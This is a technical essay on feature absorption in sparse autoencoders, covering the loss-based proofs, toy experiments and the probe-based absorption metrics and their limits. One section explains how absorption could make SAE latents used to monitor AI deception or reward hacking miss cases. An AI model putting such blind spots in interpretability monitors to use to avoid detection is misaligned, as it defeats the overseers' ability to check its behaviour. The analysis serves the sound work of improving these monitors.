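# Detecting feature absorption in sparse autoencoders without labelled concept directions

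## Sparse autoencoders and feature absorption

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to break that activity into parts a person can understand. Ideally each part corresponds to one concept, such as a place name or a type of error in computer code. Feature absorption is a systematic fault in which an SAE unit that appears to track a general concept does not activate on some instances of it, and a more specific unit represents the general concept there instead. Researchers can detect this fault for concepts they have labelled in advance, such as the first letter of a word. Detecting it for unlabelled concepts is harder and matters more in practice, because people train SAEs largely to discover concepts they had no labels for.

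### Activations, features and latents

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each token through a stack of layers. Between the words that go in and the words that come out, the model works on long lists of numbers. Interpretability researchers call these lists activations, as does Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026). A list of 2,000 numbers is also a point in a space of 2,000 dimensions, and much of the field leans on the hypothesis that a concept corresponds to a direction in that space. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, write the activation on a given input as a weighted sum of such directions:

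a = v₁w₁ + v₂w₂ + v₃w₃ + …

Each w is a fixed direction for one concept, and each v is how strongly that concept is present. On any one token, most v's are zero. A feature here is a concept that the model itself represents, idealised as one of these directions.

Models appear to have many more features than dimensions, so the features' directions cannot all be orthogonal and some must overlap. This is called superposition. Measuring a feature along its direction therefore also picks up part of any other active feature whose direction overlaps with it. The features can still be recovered in principle because so few are active at once.

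An SAE tries to undo the sum. It has a single hidden layer, normally much wider than the activation it receives, and the units of that layer are its latents. Each latent has an encoder direction, which decides when the latent fires and how strongly, and a decoder direction, which the latent adds to the output in proportion to its firing. In symbols:

z = ReLU(E a + b)

â = D z + c

The rows of E are the encoder directions and the columns of D are the decoder directions. The vectors b and c are constant offsets, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The vector z lists how strongly each latent fires, and â is the SAE's reconstruction of a. Training adjusts E, D, b and c to minimise, on average over a very large number of tokens,

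loss = ‖a − â‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + |z₃| + …)

The squared error penalizes inaccurate reconstruction. The remaining term is an L1 penalty on latent activity, weighted by λ. On its own, this penalty would have little effect, because training could halve every entry of z and double every decoder direction, lowering the penalty without changing the reconstruction. The common remedy is to fix every decoder direction at length one, as *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) also does.

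Researchers usually report the sparsity of a trained SAE as its L0, the average number of latents active per token. Some newer designs control this number more directly than the L1 penalty does. A JumpReLU SAE sets to zero any latent whose activation falls below a threshold, and a Top-k SAE keeps only the k most active latents.

The training loss rewards accurate reconstruction with little latent activity. Researchers hope that the resulting latents will match the model's features one to one, but the loss doesn't require this. Earlier work often used the word "feature" for both the latents and the model's features. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) needs to distinguish them because the fault it describes is a mismatch between a feature and the latent that seems to represent it.

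### Parent and child features

Many concepts imply others. Chanin and colleagues call one feature the parent and another the child if the parent is active whenever the child is. In their running example, "starts with S" is the parent and "short" is the child. Every "short" token starts with S, but so do many other tokens.

An SAE with one latent for each of these features can handle the word "short" in two ways.

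| | Latent | Fires on | Adds to the reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without absorption | main latent | every token that starts with S | "starts with S" |
| | "short" latent | "short" | "short" |
| With absorption | main latent | tokens that start with S, except "short" | "starts with S" |
| | "short" latent | "short" | "short" plus "starts with S" |

The SAE produces the same output for "short" in both cases, but it uses two active latents without absorption and one with it. In feature absorption, shown in the lower half of the table, the parent's latent fails to fire when the child is present, and the child's latent supplies the parent's direction instead. The main latent is the one that appears to track the parent, and the absorbing latent is the more specific one that replaces it in these cases.

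Chanin and colleagues found this pattern in Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection of SAEs for its Gemma 2 language models. In one SAE from the third layer, latent 6510 appears to detect tokens that start with S. It fires on most of them, but not on "short". Latent 1085, which responds to variants of the word "short", fires instead. Using a classifier trained on labelled spellings, the team confirmed that latent 1085 encodes the first letter.

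Absorption is easy to confuse with feature splitting, in which one general latent in a small SAE becomes several narrower latents in a larger one. For example, a "math" latent may split into latents for algebra and geometry. In another Gemma Scope SAE, Chanin and colleagues found two latents for the letter L, one that fires on tokens starting with a capital L and one that fires on tokens starting with a lowercase l. This kind of splitting does little harm, because a person can describe each latent in a phrase and combine the two to get the general concept. After absorption, the best short description of the main latent is "starts with S, with some exceptions", and the exceptions can look arbitrary.

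Absorption and splitting differ less in terms of the training objective than this suggests. Dorrell treats absorption as splitting in which one of the narrower categories is "none of the others". That seems to explain correctly where absorption comes from, but it does not make the leftover category easier for a person to recognise.

Absorption can also be confused with feature hedging, the mixing of correlated features into one latent, which appears in SAEs with too few latents. Shi and colleagues trace hedging to the reconstruction term of the loss, whereas absorption comes from the pressure for sparsity. *HiPACE* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) uses "absorption" differently, for a parent and its children collapsing into one shared direction, as when "fruit", "apple" and "banana" no longer have separate latents. In the spelling example, the "short" latent survives, but the main latent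 fails to respond to one of the words it should cover.

### Why the training loss favours absorption

Chanin and colleagues give a short proof, for two features and two latents, that absorption lowers the loss. Let the orthogonal unit vectors f₁ and f₂ be the directions of the parent and child features. Each feature has strength 1 whenever it is present. The child never occurs without the parent, so the SAE receives only three kinds of input: 0, f₁, and f₁ + f₂. Let p₁₀ be the probability that the parent occurs alone and p₁₁ the probability that both occur together.

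The proof then considers a family of SAEs indexed by a number d between 0 and 1, which measures how much of the parent the child's latent has absorbed:

- The main latent has encoder direction f₁ − d·f₂ and decoder direction f₁.
- The child's latent has encoder direction f₂ and decoder direction f₂ + d·f₁.

A latent's activation is the dot product of its encoder direction with the input, or zero if that product is negative. The autoencoder has no offsets. At d = 0 each latent matches its feature exactly, and at d = 1 absorption is complete.

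| Input | Probability | Main latent | Child's latent | Reconstruction | Total activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | the rest | 0 | 0 | nothing | 0 |
| f₁ | p₁₀ | 1 | 0 | f₁ | 1 |
| f₁ + f₂ | p₁₁ | 1 − d | 1 | (1 − d)f₁ + (f₂ + d·f₁) = f₁ + f₂ | 2 − d |

The last row carries the argument. As d rises, the main latent contributes less of f₁ and the child's latent contributes more, and the two changes cancel. Reconstruction is therefore perfect for every value of d, and the squared error has no preference among them. The L1 penalty does. Its expected size, leaving out the factor λ, is

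p₁₁(2 − d) + p₁₀

which falls steadily as d rises, at the rate p₁₁. So long as the child ever occurs, the cheapest member of the family is the one with complete absorption.

In the toy experiment that accompanies the proof, the parent is present on a quarter of inputs and the child on one in twenty, so p₁₁ = 0.05 and p₁₀ = 0.20. The incentive is a drop in loss from 0.30 at d = 0 to 0.25 at d = 1.

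This somewhat overstates the saving. The decoder direction f₂ + d·f₁ is longer than one, and the penalty in the proof does not count the extra length. If decoder directions must have length one, as they commonly do in practice, the child's latent must fire at √(1 + d²) instead of 1 to compensate. The penalty becomes p₁₁(1 − d + √(1 + d²)) + p₁₀, which still falls steadily as d goes from 0 to 1 but ends at about 0.27. The penalty therefore still favours absorption, but complete absorption reduces it by roughly a tenth on these two features rather than a sixth.

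As Shi and colleagues point out, the proof compares SAEs only within one hand-picked family and assumes perpendicular features of fixed strength. It does not show that the best possible SAE absorbs features.

Dorrell's analysis removes several of these restrictions. He derives conditions that must hold at any local optimum of the loss, where no small change reduces it, without assuming anything about how the data arose. One consequence is that no such optimum contains a latent that fires only when another latent fires, unless the two have the same decoder direction.

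Suppose a main latent and a child's latent have decoder directions of length one that meet at an angle θ, and the child's latent never fires without the main one. Adding a small multiple ε of the main latent's decoder direction to the child's leaves the reconstruction unchanged if, wherever the child's latent fires, the main latent's activation is lowered by ε times the child's activation. This is always possible because the main latent is active there too. For each unit of activity in the child's latent, the main latent's activation falls by ε, while the child's rises by about ε·cos θ once its decoder direction is rescaled to length one. Total activation therefore falls by about ε(1 − cos θ), which is positive unless the two directions coincide. The arrangement in which both latents fire on "short" is thus unstable at any other angle. Under complete absorption, the two latents never fire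 together, so this kind of step is no longer possible.

Dorrell's conditions are necessary for optimality, but meeting them does not prove that a solution is optimal. They also assume that training can choose each latent's activation freely, whereas a real SAE has to compute it with an encoder. This idealisation seems to hold up fairly well. Dorrell tested an SAE trained on GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, and found no violations in about 14 million pairs of latents on the kind of text it was trained on. Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, reach a related conclusion for a broader family of methods that includes JumpReLU and Top-k SAEs. In their analysis, hierarchical concepts produce absorption patterns that are partial minima, where adjusting the encoder alone or the decoder alone brings no improvement.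 Training can settle at such a point even when a better solution exists.

### The four-feature experiment

Absorption provably lowers the training loss, but ordinary training might still not produce it. Chanin and colleagues tested this on artificial data where they knew the true features. They drew four perpendicular unit vectors in a 50-dimensional space, one for each feature. Feature 0 is present with probability 0.25 and features 1, 2 and 3 with probability 0.05 each, always at strength 1. Each training input is the sum of the features present. They trained an SAE with four latents on 100 million of these inputs, using an L1 penalty.

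They began with four features that occur independently of each other, and the SAE recovered all of them. Each latent's decoder direction matched one true feature, and its encoder responded only to that feature.

They then changed one thing. Feature 1 could now occur only when feature 0 did, although it still appeared in 5% of inputs overall, which works out at a fifth of feature 0's appearances. Features 2 and 3 stayed independent, and the SAE recovered them as before. The other two latents took on the form that the proof describes:

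- The main latent's decoder direction is still feature 0, exactly. Its encoder has acquired a negative component along feature 1, so the latent fires when feature 0 is present without feature 1 and falls silent when both are present.
- The child's latent still has an encoder that responds to feature 1 alone. Its decoder direction is now a blend of feature 0 and feature 1.

When both features are present, only the child's latent fires, with an activation of about 1.42. This is close to √2, the activation expected when a unit-length decoder direction reconstructs all of f₁ + f₂.

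This setting is very favourable to the SAE. It has no noise or superposition, the SAE has one latent for every feature, and a solution with perfect reconstruction and fully interpretable latents exists. Only the dependence of feature 1 on feature 0 changed between the two runs, so the hierarchy and the sparsity penalty together are the most plausible explanation for the result.

Absorption can also occur without an L1 penalty. Chanin and colleagues found the same pattern when they repeated the experiment with a batch Top-k SAE, which instead limits the number of active latents across a batch of inputs. They used twelve features, with the parent present 40% of the time and the child present in 60% of those cases. Absorption improves this SAE's reconstruction because using one latent in place of two frees the other for some other feature.

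Absorption can also be partial, meaning that the main latent still fires when the child is present, but more weakly than it should. This happened in a version of the four-feature experiment where 5% of the child's appearances came without the parent. The main latent fired at 1.00 on the parent alone and at 0.67 when both features were present. Absorption therefore does not require one concept to strictly imply another, which matters because few concepts outside spelling and taxonomy imply each other without exception. Variation in feature strength can also produce partial absorption.

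### Latents as classifiers

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, and they conclude that latents may be inherently unreliable as classifiers. They single out bias and deception as cases where this would be a problem. Someone who monitors a latent for signs of deception cares most about the instances it misses, and absorption causes such misses. These misses are also hard to notice, because people commonly judge what a latent tracks by reading the passages on which it fires most strongly. Those passages may all be good examples of the concept, but they will not include an absorbed instance, because the latent's activation on that instance is zero.

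Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 lists SAE features among the interpretability methods it tried as practical tools in its alignment assessment. *Section 4b*, an unofficial summary of the later card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes an automated pipeline that picked out latents for concepts such as deception and reward hacking (gaming the training signal instead of doing the task). The pipeline then flagged training transcripts on which those latents reached the 99th percentile of their activation. If a narrower latent, such as one for false claims about test results, had absorbed part of the deception feature, the general deception latent would be zero on transcripts containing those claims, and no threshold on it would flag them. This example extrapolates from spelling, where there is good evidence for absorption, to deception, where there is much less.

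*The Secret Agenda* (2025) reports that latents explicitly labelled as deception-related failed to prevent clear cases of strategic lying. It suggests that automatic labelling may capture deception poorly, or that strategic deception may arise from computations too distributed to show up in single latents. Absorption could also produce similar-looking failures, so the reported failures alone do not identify the cause.

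Good performance by an SAE as a whole does not show that any one latent is reliable. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) compares deception classifiers that read the raw activations of Gemma-2-27B with classifiers that read SAE latents from the same model, and the SAE versions score about the same or slightly lower on most datasets. A classifier that reads many latents can use the absorbing latents as well as the main one, so it can recover what the main latent misses, but a person who monitors only the main latent cannot. Measuring how much that person misses requires an independent record of where the concept occurs. For "starts with S", the spelling of each word provides that record, but there is no comparably simple check for deception.

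## What the probe does in the existing absorption metrics

When a word starts with S but the SAE latent for that feature doesn't fire, the latent has failed only if the language model's activations contain the feature at the layer where the SAE reads them. The word's spelling can't show whether they do. The two main absorption metrics therefore use a linear probe, a simple classifier that researchers train on the model's activations to recognise a labelled concept. The probe serves several purposes in these metrics, and an unsupervised detector would need a substitute for each.

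### A probe for each letter

Chanin and colleagues worked with single tokens made of English letters. They put each token in a prompt that gives a few examples, such as "tartan has the first letter: T", and leaves the last answer blank. Gemma 2 2B, the model they used most, is good at filling in the blank for tokens of any length.

They recorded the activation at that token in the residual stream, the list of numbers that each layer of the model reads from and adds to. They then trained a logistic regression for each letter on 80% of the tokens and tested it on the other 20%. For the letter S, this produces a direction p in activation space and a cut-off. The probe classifies a token as starting with S if its activation extends past the cut-off along p.

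The next step is to find the main latents for each letter. One way is to compare the probe direction with every latent's encoder direction, and usually one or two latents are far more similar to the probe than the rest. The metric itself uses k-sparse probing, which gives nearly the same answer. This method fits a classifier to the SAE's latents, keeps the k latents with the largest weights, and fits a new classifier to those k alone. The new classifier is judged by its F1 score, which combines precision (the share of its positive predictions that are right) with recall (the share of true instances that it finds). Starting from one latent, the procedure adds another main latent if this raises F1 by more than 0.03.

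This rule keeps ordinary feature splitting from looking like absorption. In the SAE with separate latents for capital and lowercase L, adding the second latent raises F1 by about 0.08, and each further latent adds less than 0.01, so the first two count as main latents. If only the capital-L latent counted, every word starting with a lowercase l would look like a miss.

### Latents 6510 and 1085

In the Gemma Scope example described earlier, latent 6510, the main "starts with S" latent, has an F1 of 0.81 but does not fire on "short", and latent 1085 fires instead. The probe still classifies "short" correctly, and the model can spell it.

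This pattern alone doesn't establish absorption, because the SAE might have lost the spelling information on this token. Chanin and colleagues therefore checked whether latent 1085 supplies it. The cosine between its decoder direction and the probe direction is 0.12, about a fifth of the cosine for latent 6510. However, they report that latent 1085 fires on "short" about five times as strongly as latent 6510, presumably meaning latent 6510's usual strength on other S words, since it doesn't fire on "short". A latent adds its activation times this cosine along the probe direction, so the two factors of five roughly cancel, and latent 1085 contributes about as much of "starts with S" as latent 6510 normally would.

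They then tested whether the model uses this contribution. A language model gives each possible next token a score, called a logit, before turning the scores into probabilities. The test tracks

m = logit of the correct letter − average logit of the other 25 letters

and measures how far m falls when a latent's activation becomes zero. To keep the SAE's own reconstruction errors from disturbing the model, the team added the missing part of the activation back in. Ablating latent 1085 had an effect of more than 6 on m, while the effect of every other latent was well below 0.5.

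Another possible explanation was that the model might work out the first letter from the word's identity, in which case any latent for "short" would affect spelling, whatever its relation to the probe. To test this, Chanin and colleagues removed the component along p from latent 1085 and repeated the ablation with what remained. The latent no longer had a significant effect. The cosine between its decoder direction and p is 0.12, so the removed component accounts for only about 1.4% of the direction's squared length, yet it was responsible for nearly all of the latent's influence on spelling. This is strong evidence of absorption for one word, and obtaining it required p.

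### From one case to a rate

The ablation metric applies much the same reasoning to many tokens. For each letter, it works as follows:

1. Find the main latents by k-sparse probing.
2. Collect the test tokens that the probe classifies correctly but on which every main latent is silent. If there are more than 200, take a random 200 and estimate the total from them.
3. For each of these tokens, estimate how far ablating each latent would lower m. Chanin and colleagues used integrated gradients, an approximation that avoids running the model again for every latent.
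4. Count the token as absorbed if the latent with the largest effect has a cosine above 0.025 with the probe and an effect at least 1.0 larger than that of the next latent.

The absorption rate is then

number of absorbed tokens / number of tokens the probe classifies correctly as starting with the letter

Suppose the probe correctly classifies 1,000 tokens that start with S, the main latents miss 150 of them, and 60 of those misses pass the test in step 4. The absorption rate is 6%, although the main latents miss 15% of the tokens. The other 90 misses might have another cause or be a form of absorption that the test excludes.

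Chanin and colleagues chose the thresholds by inspecting the data, and they report that a range of values would work about as well: 0.01 to 0.05 for the gain in F1, 0 to 0.05 for the cosine, and 0.5 to 3.0 for the lead in ablation effect. They describe the cosine threshold as mainly a quick filter that avoids needless ablations. It can do little more than that, because in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B's residual stream, roughly one random direction in nine has a cosine above 0.025 with any given direction. It is therefore mainly the ablation that separates absorbing latents from chance alignments.

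Ablation also limits where the metric can be used. Around layer 18 of 26, Gemma 2 2B moves the first-letter information from the word's position to the position where it will produce its answer. After that, ablating a latent at the word's position has little effect on the answer, however much absorption there is. Chanin and colleagues therefore restricted their analysis to layers 0 to 17, though they expect absorption to continue in later layers. The method also needs a prompt that reliably gets the model to express the concept in a single token. Such a prompt is easy to write for spelling but would be awkward for most concepts.

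Chanin and colleagues say the metric probably underestimates absorption. It requires the main latents to be completely inactive, which excludes partial absorption. It also requires one latent to dominate, which excludes cases where two or more latents share the parent's direction.

These would be serious faults in a general detector, but the metric was designed only to establish that absorption exists in real language models and affects their output. Counting only the clearest cases makes sense for that purpose, and I see no reason to think the metric fails at it. But this caution also makes a low rate hard to interpret, since an SAE with a lot of partial absorption could have one.

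### Projection in place of ablation

Chanin and colleagues also sketched looser versions of the metric. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a suite of eight evaluations for SAEs, turned them into a standard test. The SAEBench team had inspected SAEs by hand and found that in some of them, most cases of absorption were partial, shared between several latents, or both.

The SAEBench metric keeps the probe and the procedure for choosing main latents, but it drops the ablation. Instead, it measures how much each latent adds along the probe direction. With p scaled to length one, the contribution of latent i on a given token is

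zᵢ (Dᵢ · p)

where zᵢ is the latent's activation and Dᵢ its decoder direction. Let M be the total contribution of the main latents and A the total contribution of the other latents, counting only those whose contribution is positive. A token qualifies if the probe classifies it correctly and M is smaller than a · p, the full activation's projection onto the probe direction. In other words, the main latents have to leave some of the concept unaccounted for. The token's score is then

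A / (A + M)

and tokens that don't qualify score zero. The SAE's overall score is the average over all the test tokens that the probe classifies correctly.

The SAEBench score and the ablation metric differ in the two-feature proof from the previous section, with d as the degree of absorption. If the probe direction is exactly the parent's direction, then on an input with both features the main latent contributes 1 − d and the child's latent contributes d, so the SAEBench score is d. The ablation metric would record no absorption until d reached 1 and the main latent stopped firing.

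Dropping the ablation also makes the metric usable at every layer, but it removes the evidence that the model uses what the absorbing latent contributes. A probe can pick up information that the model doesn't use in its answer. It can also pick up the wrong information. For example, if "Short" was among the training tokens, the probe for S might include a little of the direction for the word itself, and the "short" latent would then project onto the probe without any absorption. For latent 1085, the second ablation counts against this explanation, because removing a small component along p would have left most of the word's identity in place, but the projection metric has no equivalent check.

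Another weakness is that the metric counts only positive contributions. It has optional filters for the minimum cosine, the minimum share of the projection and the number of absorbing latents, but the published settings effectively turn all three off. Suppose the main latent supplies 90% of the concept, some other latents add 20% between them, and the rest subtract 10%. The total is correct, yet the score is 0.2 / 1.1, or about 18%, and some of that may be chance overlap. This problem should get worse as more latents fire. But Karvonen and colleagues found less absorption at higher L0, so it does not seem to dominate their results.

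### Thresholds and scores in later papers

Absorption scores from different papers are hard to compare, partly because papers differ on whether a higher score is better. Karvonen and colleagues publish one minus the absorption score, so that higher is better, and *AbsTopK* (Zhu, Khalili and Zhu, 2025) does the same in its comparison of SAE designs. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili, 2025) also treats higher scores as better, and reports absorption, full absorption and the number of split features separately.

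In *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, Dalili and Mahdavi (2026) propose SASA, which replaces single latents with small groups of directions that activate together. They report mean absorption and full absorption, and lower is better for both. Mean absorption resembles the SAEBench score, while full absorption counts only tokens on which all the main latents are inactive. They present their thresholds as SAEBench's own, but these differ from the settings Karvonen and colleagues published.

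| | Chanin and colleagues | Karvonen and colleagues | Dalili and Mahdavi, mean | Dalili and Mahdavi, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 gain that admits a main latent | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Main latents | silent | may fire | may fire | silent |
| Minimum cosine with the probe | 0.025 | no minimum | 0.1 | 0.025 |
| Absorbing latents counted | one | any number | up to three | one |
| Size of contribution | ablation effect 1.0 ahead of the next | no minimum | 40% of the projection, combined | 40% of the projection |

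These choices can change the results considerably. For a Top-k SAE trained on GPT-2 small with an L0 of 60, Dalili and Mahdavi report mean absorption of 11.6% and full absorption of 22.0%. The mean should be at least as high as the full figure, because a token with silent main latents should score 100% towards the mean. The cosine thresholds probably explain the discrepancy, since an absorbing latent with a cosine between 0.025 and 0.1 counts towards full absorption but not towards the mean. Chanin and colleagues found that most absorbing latents have cosines of about 0.05 to 0.15, so a threshold of 0.1 falls in the middle of that range, and latent 1085, at 0.12, would only just pass.

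Partial absorption also matters. On a published SAE for the larger language model Mistral-7B, Dalili and Mahdavi measured mean absorption of 66.1% but full absorption of only 17.0%. A metric that counts only cases where the main latent is silent would make that SAE look much better.

Even the direction of the relationship between absorption and L0 varies between studies. On Gemma 2 2B, both Chanin and colleagues and Karvonen and colleagues found that absorption falls as L0 rises. In Dalili and Mahdavi's GPT-2 experiments, mean first-letter absorption rises with L0 for all three standard designs trained at the same width. For the batch Top-k SAE, it rises from 9.1% at an L0 of 60 to 32.4% at 240. The language models, training runs and thresholds all differ, so it is unclear which of them is responsible for the opposite trends.

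### From first letters to concept families

All the results so far concern spelling, an unusual thing for a language model to represent. Dalili and Mahdavi extended the test to ten families of concepts, each with 4 to 16 members: weekdays, months, countries, US cities, numbers, colours, directions, seasons, languages and animals. The family is the parent feature and its members are the children, so a "weekday" latent that fails to activate on "Tuesday" may be a case of absorption.

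They collected examples of each member from ordinary text, along with background tokens, and trained one linear probe per family to recognise membership. The rest of the procedure follows their first-letter test, with the same thresholds. The results below show mean absorption, with standard deviations over three seeds, for SAEs trained on GPT-2 small with an L0 of 120. A Matryoshka SAE learns latents at several levels of abstraction at once.

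| Design | First letters | Concept families |
|---|---|---|
| Top-k | 21.7% ± 3.0 | 52.7% ± 18.0 |
| Batch Top-k | 25.3% ± 2.3 | 55.2% ± 1.4 |
| Matryoshka | 37.5% ± 3.5 | 46.4% ± 3.6 |
| SASA | 11.3% ± 0.9 | 23.9% ± 4.4 |

Every design has higher absorption scores for concept families than for first letters, which suggests that the problem is not limited to spelling. The Matryoshka SAE has the most absorption on first letters but the least of the three standard designs on concept families, although the Top-k result varies too much between seeds for the concept-family ranking to be reliable. By contrast, Karvonen and colleagues found that on Gemma 2 2B, Matryoshka SAEs had the least first-letter absorption of all the designs they tested.

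A first-letter score therefore seems to be a poor guide to how an SAE handles other concepts. This weakens Gupte and colleagues' suggestion that an SAE could still recover abstract and structured features after they removed a quarter or half of its weights. They found little change in its absorption scores, but their absorption test covered only first letters.

SASA's advantage on the families may partly reflect the test, which treats a group of six directions as one unit and compares it with single latents. When Dalili and Mahdavi reduced the groups to two directions, mean family absorption rose from 23.9% to 43.4%, close to the Matryoshka result. First-letter absorption, for which they scored each direction separately, rose only from 11.3% to 13.9%.

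A family probe also may not detect a general feature for the family. The first-letter test evaluates the probe on tokens outside its training set, but in the family test every member appears in both the training and the test examples. A probe for seasons could therefore succeed by adding separate directions for spring, summer, autumn and winter, even if the model had no general "season" feature. If those four directions were perpendicular and equally weighted, each would have a cosine of 0.5 with the probe, and the latent for "winter" could look as if it had absorbed a parent feature that does not exist. The rule for admitting extra main latents would catch some of these cases by treating the member latents as a split. Testing the probe on members left out of its training set would be a more direct check.

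### What is lost without the probe

The probe's labels determine which concept the metric tests, so a concept that nobody has labelled is never tested. The 26 letters and ten families make 36 concepts, whereas even a small Gemma Scope SAE has about 16,000 latents. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that their supervised metrics examine only a fraction of each SAE's latents. Without labels, a detector has no obvious place to start. It could examine every pair of latents, but an SAE of that size has about 134 million pairs.

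The probe also identifies the main latent, or the group of main latents when a feature has split. A latent might fire on every word that starts with S except "short". It could be a faulty detector of "starts with S" or a perfect detector of something narrower, and its activations would be the same in both cases. Missing "short" is an error only relative to a chosen concept. Without a chosen concept, it is difficult to tell an absorbed latent from one that is specific for good reason, or from one half of a harmless split, such as between capital and lowercase L.

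The probe also measures how much of the parent another latent carries. Ablation alone cannot replace it here, because a latent for "short" might matter to the model's output for many reasons, and the ablation metric also needs labels to choose the prompt and the correct answer. The main latent's decoder direction is a more promising substitute, because it still matched the parent exactly after absorption in the four-feature experiment. It would be less accurate in a real SAE. The figures for latent 1085 imply that latent 6510 has a cosine of only about 0.6 with the probe direction, though the probe direction is itself an estimate. Chanin and colleagues suggest that an asymmetry between encoder and decoder weights may also be a sign of absorption.

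Finally, the probe establishes where the main latent should have fired. Labels show that "short" starts with S, and the probe shows that this information is present in the activation. With labels alone, a researcher could not tell absorption from a failure of the language model to represent the concept. This distinction matters in practice, as Karvonen and colleagues found substantially different patterns in their supervised metrics on Pythia-160M, a much smaller model than Gemma 2 2B, which they attribute to weaker representations of concepts such as spelling.

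Without labels or a probe, latent 6510's failure to fire on "short" looks the same as its correct inactivity on "table". A detector could check whether the activation for "short" still projects onto the latent's decoder direction, and treat a large projection as a sign that the latent should have fired. But because of superposition, unrelated features can also produce a large projection.

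## Why activations alone may not determine the true features

Without labels or a probe, the claim that latent 6510 should have fired on "short" must mean that the language model represents the feature "starts with S" on that token. Nobody observes the model's features directly. An unsupervised detector has only the activations and an SAE trained on them, so it can succeed only if these determine what the features are.

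There is an argument that sometimes they do not. It has four premises:

1. A latent is absorbed only relative to some set of features. If the parent feature is absent on a token, the main latent is right to be silent there.
2. Two different sets of features can produce the same activations at the same rates.
3. SAE training depends only on the activations and on random choices such as the starting weights. Two models with the same activations therefore yield the same SAE, if the random choices also match.
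4. A detector that takes only the SAE and the activations as input gives the same verdict whenever these are the same.

If two sets of features produce the same activations but imply different answers about whether the main latent should have fired, the detector's result is wrong for one of them. Most of this follows from the definition of absorption and from what the procedures take as input. The claim that different features can produce identical activations needs support, but one example is enough to establish it.

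### Two worlds with the same activations

The following illustration uses two imaginary language models and two perpendicular unit vectors, f₁ and f₂.

- In world A, the model's features are f₁ and f₂. Each has strength 1 when present, and f₂ never appears without f₁.
- In world B, the model's features are f₁ and the combined direction f₁ + f₂. They never occur together.

The table shows the activations in both worlds, along with the SAE that the L1 penalty favours in the two-feature proof. That SAE's main latent has decoder direction f₁, and its other latent has decoder direction f₁ + f₂.

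| Activation | Share of inputs | Features present in world A | Features present in world B | Main latent | Other latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | none | none | 0 | 0 |
| f₁ | 20% | f₁ | f₁ | 1 | 0 |
| f₁ + f₂ | 5% | f₁ and f₂ | f₁ + f₂ | 0 | 1 |

In world A, this SAE has complete absorption, because the main latent does not fire on the last row, where f₁ is present. In world B, it has no absorption, because each latent fires exactly when its own feature is present. An SAE with decoder directions f₁ and f₂ would be correct in world A but not in world B. There, its main latent would fire on 5% of inputs where its feature is absent, and its other latent would not match any feature.

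World B sounds contrived if f₁ stands for "starts with S, unless the word is *short*", but less so if f₁ is active on rectangles with unequal sides and f₁ + f₂ is active on squares. The features are then "rectangle" and "square" in world A and "oblong" and "square" in world B, and English has a word for each.

Because these two worlds produce identical distributions of activations, no statistic of the activations and the SAE can distinguish them, however much data is collected. This includes the encoder and decoder weights, how often latents fire alone or together, the reconstruction error, and comparisons with other SAEs trained on the same activations. Absorption may still be detectable in other cases, because the example has fixed strengths, an implication without exceptions and no noise, and real features may differ in all these respects.

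A linear probe would not distinguish the two worlds either. Suppose a researcher labels the last two rows "starts with S" and the first row "does not". In both worlds, the best separating direction is f₁, and the SAEBench metric would give the last row an absorption score of 1. As with the season probe, the probe's success does not show that the model represents the concept as a single feature. The existing projection metric therefore assumes something like world A, at least for the concepts it tests.

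### Facts that would separate the two worlds

One such fact is that the parent's strength varies independently of the child's. Suppose that in world A both strengths vary this way between 0.5 and 1.5. When both features are present, the activations fill a two-dimensional patch. World B cannot produce this patch, because two features that never occur together can only produce points along two lines.

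This rules out world B as stated, but some ambiguity remains. If v₁ and v₂ are the strengths of f₁ and f₂, then for any number d

v₁f₁ + v₂f₂ = (v₁ − d·v₂)f₁ + v₂(f₂ + d·f₁)

The right-hand side describes a model whose child feature points along f₂ + d·f₁ and whose parent feature is somewhat weaker when the child is present. Strengths cannot be negative, so this description works only if v₁ − d·v₂ never falls below zero. With strengths between 0.5 and 1.5, that allows any d up to one third. In all these descriptions except the limiting one, the parent is active on exactly the same inputs, so a main latent that is inactive whenever the child is present is wrong under each of them. A main latent that only fires more weakly might be partially absorbed or exactly right. Varying strengths can therefore reveal complete absorption but leave some partial absorption undecidable. The variation does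 not help if the two strengths rise and fall in proportion.

Exceptions to the hierarchy, where f₂ occurs without f₁, would favour world A only if we prefer fewer features. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) points out that no method can separate two completely correlated concepts without further assumptions, but that a few examples where they differ make it possible in theory. In the two-worlds example, f₁ already occurs without f₂ on 20% of inputs, which is not enough to tell the worlds apart. If f₂ also occurred alone, the activations would include f₂ itself, which world B could not explain with its two features but could if it had a third feature along f₂.

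In *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, Anders, Neo and colleagues (2024) tested a related case, using data with two sets of two features where each input combined one feature from each set. The SAEs mostly learned the four combinations instead of the four individual features. Anders and colleagues concede that when features always occur in pairs, the pairs may be the more natural basis. When they let features occur alone on 75% of inputs, more SAEs found the individual features, but many still did not. This setting is unusually hard because the toy model represents four features in only two dimensions, and there are as many pairs as individual features. With ten shapes and ten colours, there would be 100 pairs but only 20 individual features, so a preference for small dictionaries would favour the individual features.

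Choosing the simpler description also requires a definition of simplicity. Both worlds have two features, so counting features does not decide between them. World A uses 0.30 active features per input on average and world B uses 0.25, so sparsity favours world B. A code that exploited the dependence between f₁ and f₂ would need the same number of bits in either world to record which features are present, because both worlds have the same three outcomes at the same rates. Favouring world A requires another criterion, such as a preference for nearly perpendicular feature directions. The features in world B have a cosine of 0.71, while two random directions in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B typically have a cosine of about 0.02. A shared parent feature is a natural explanation for such a large overlap, but it is still an assumption about how models arrange their features.

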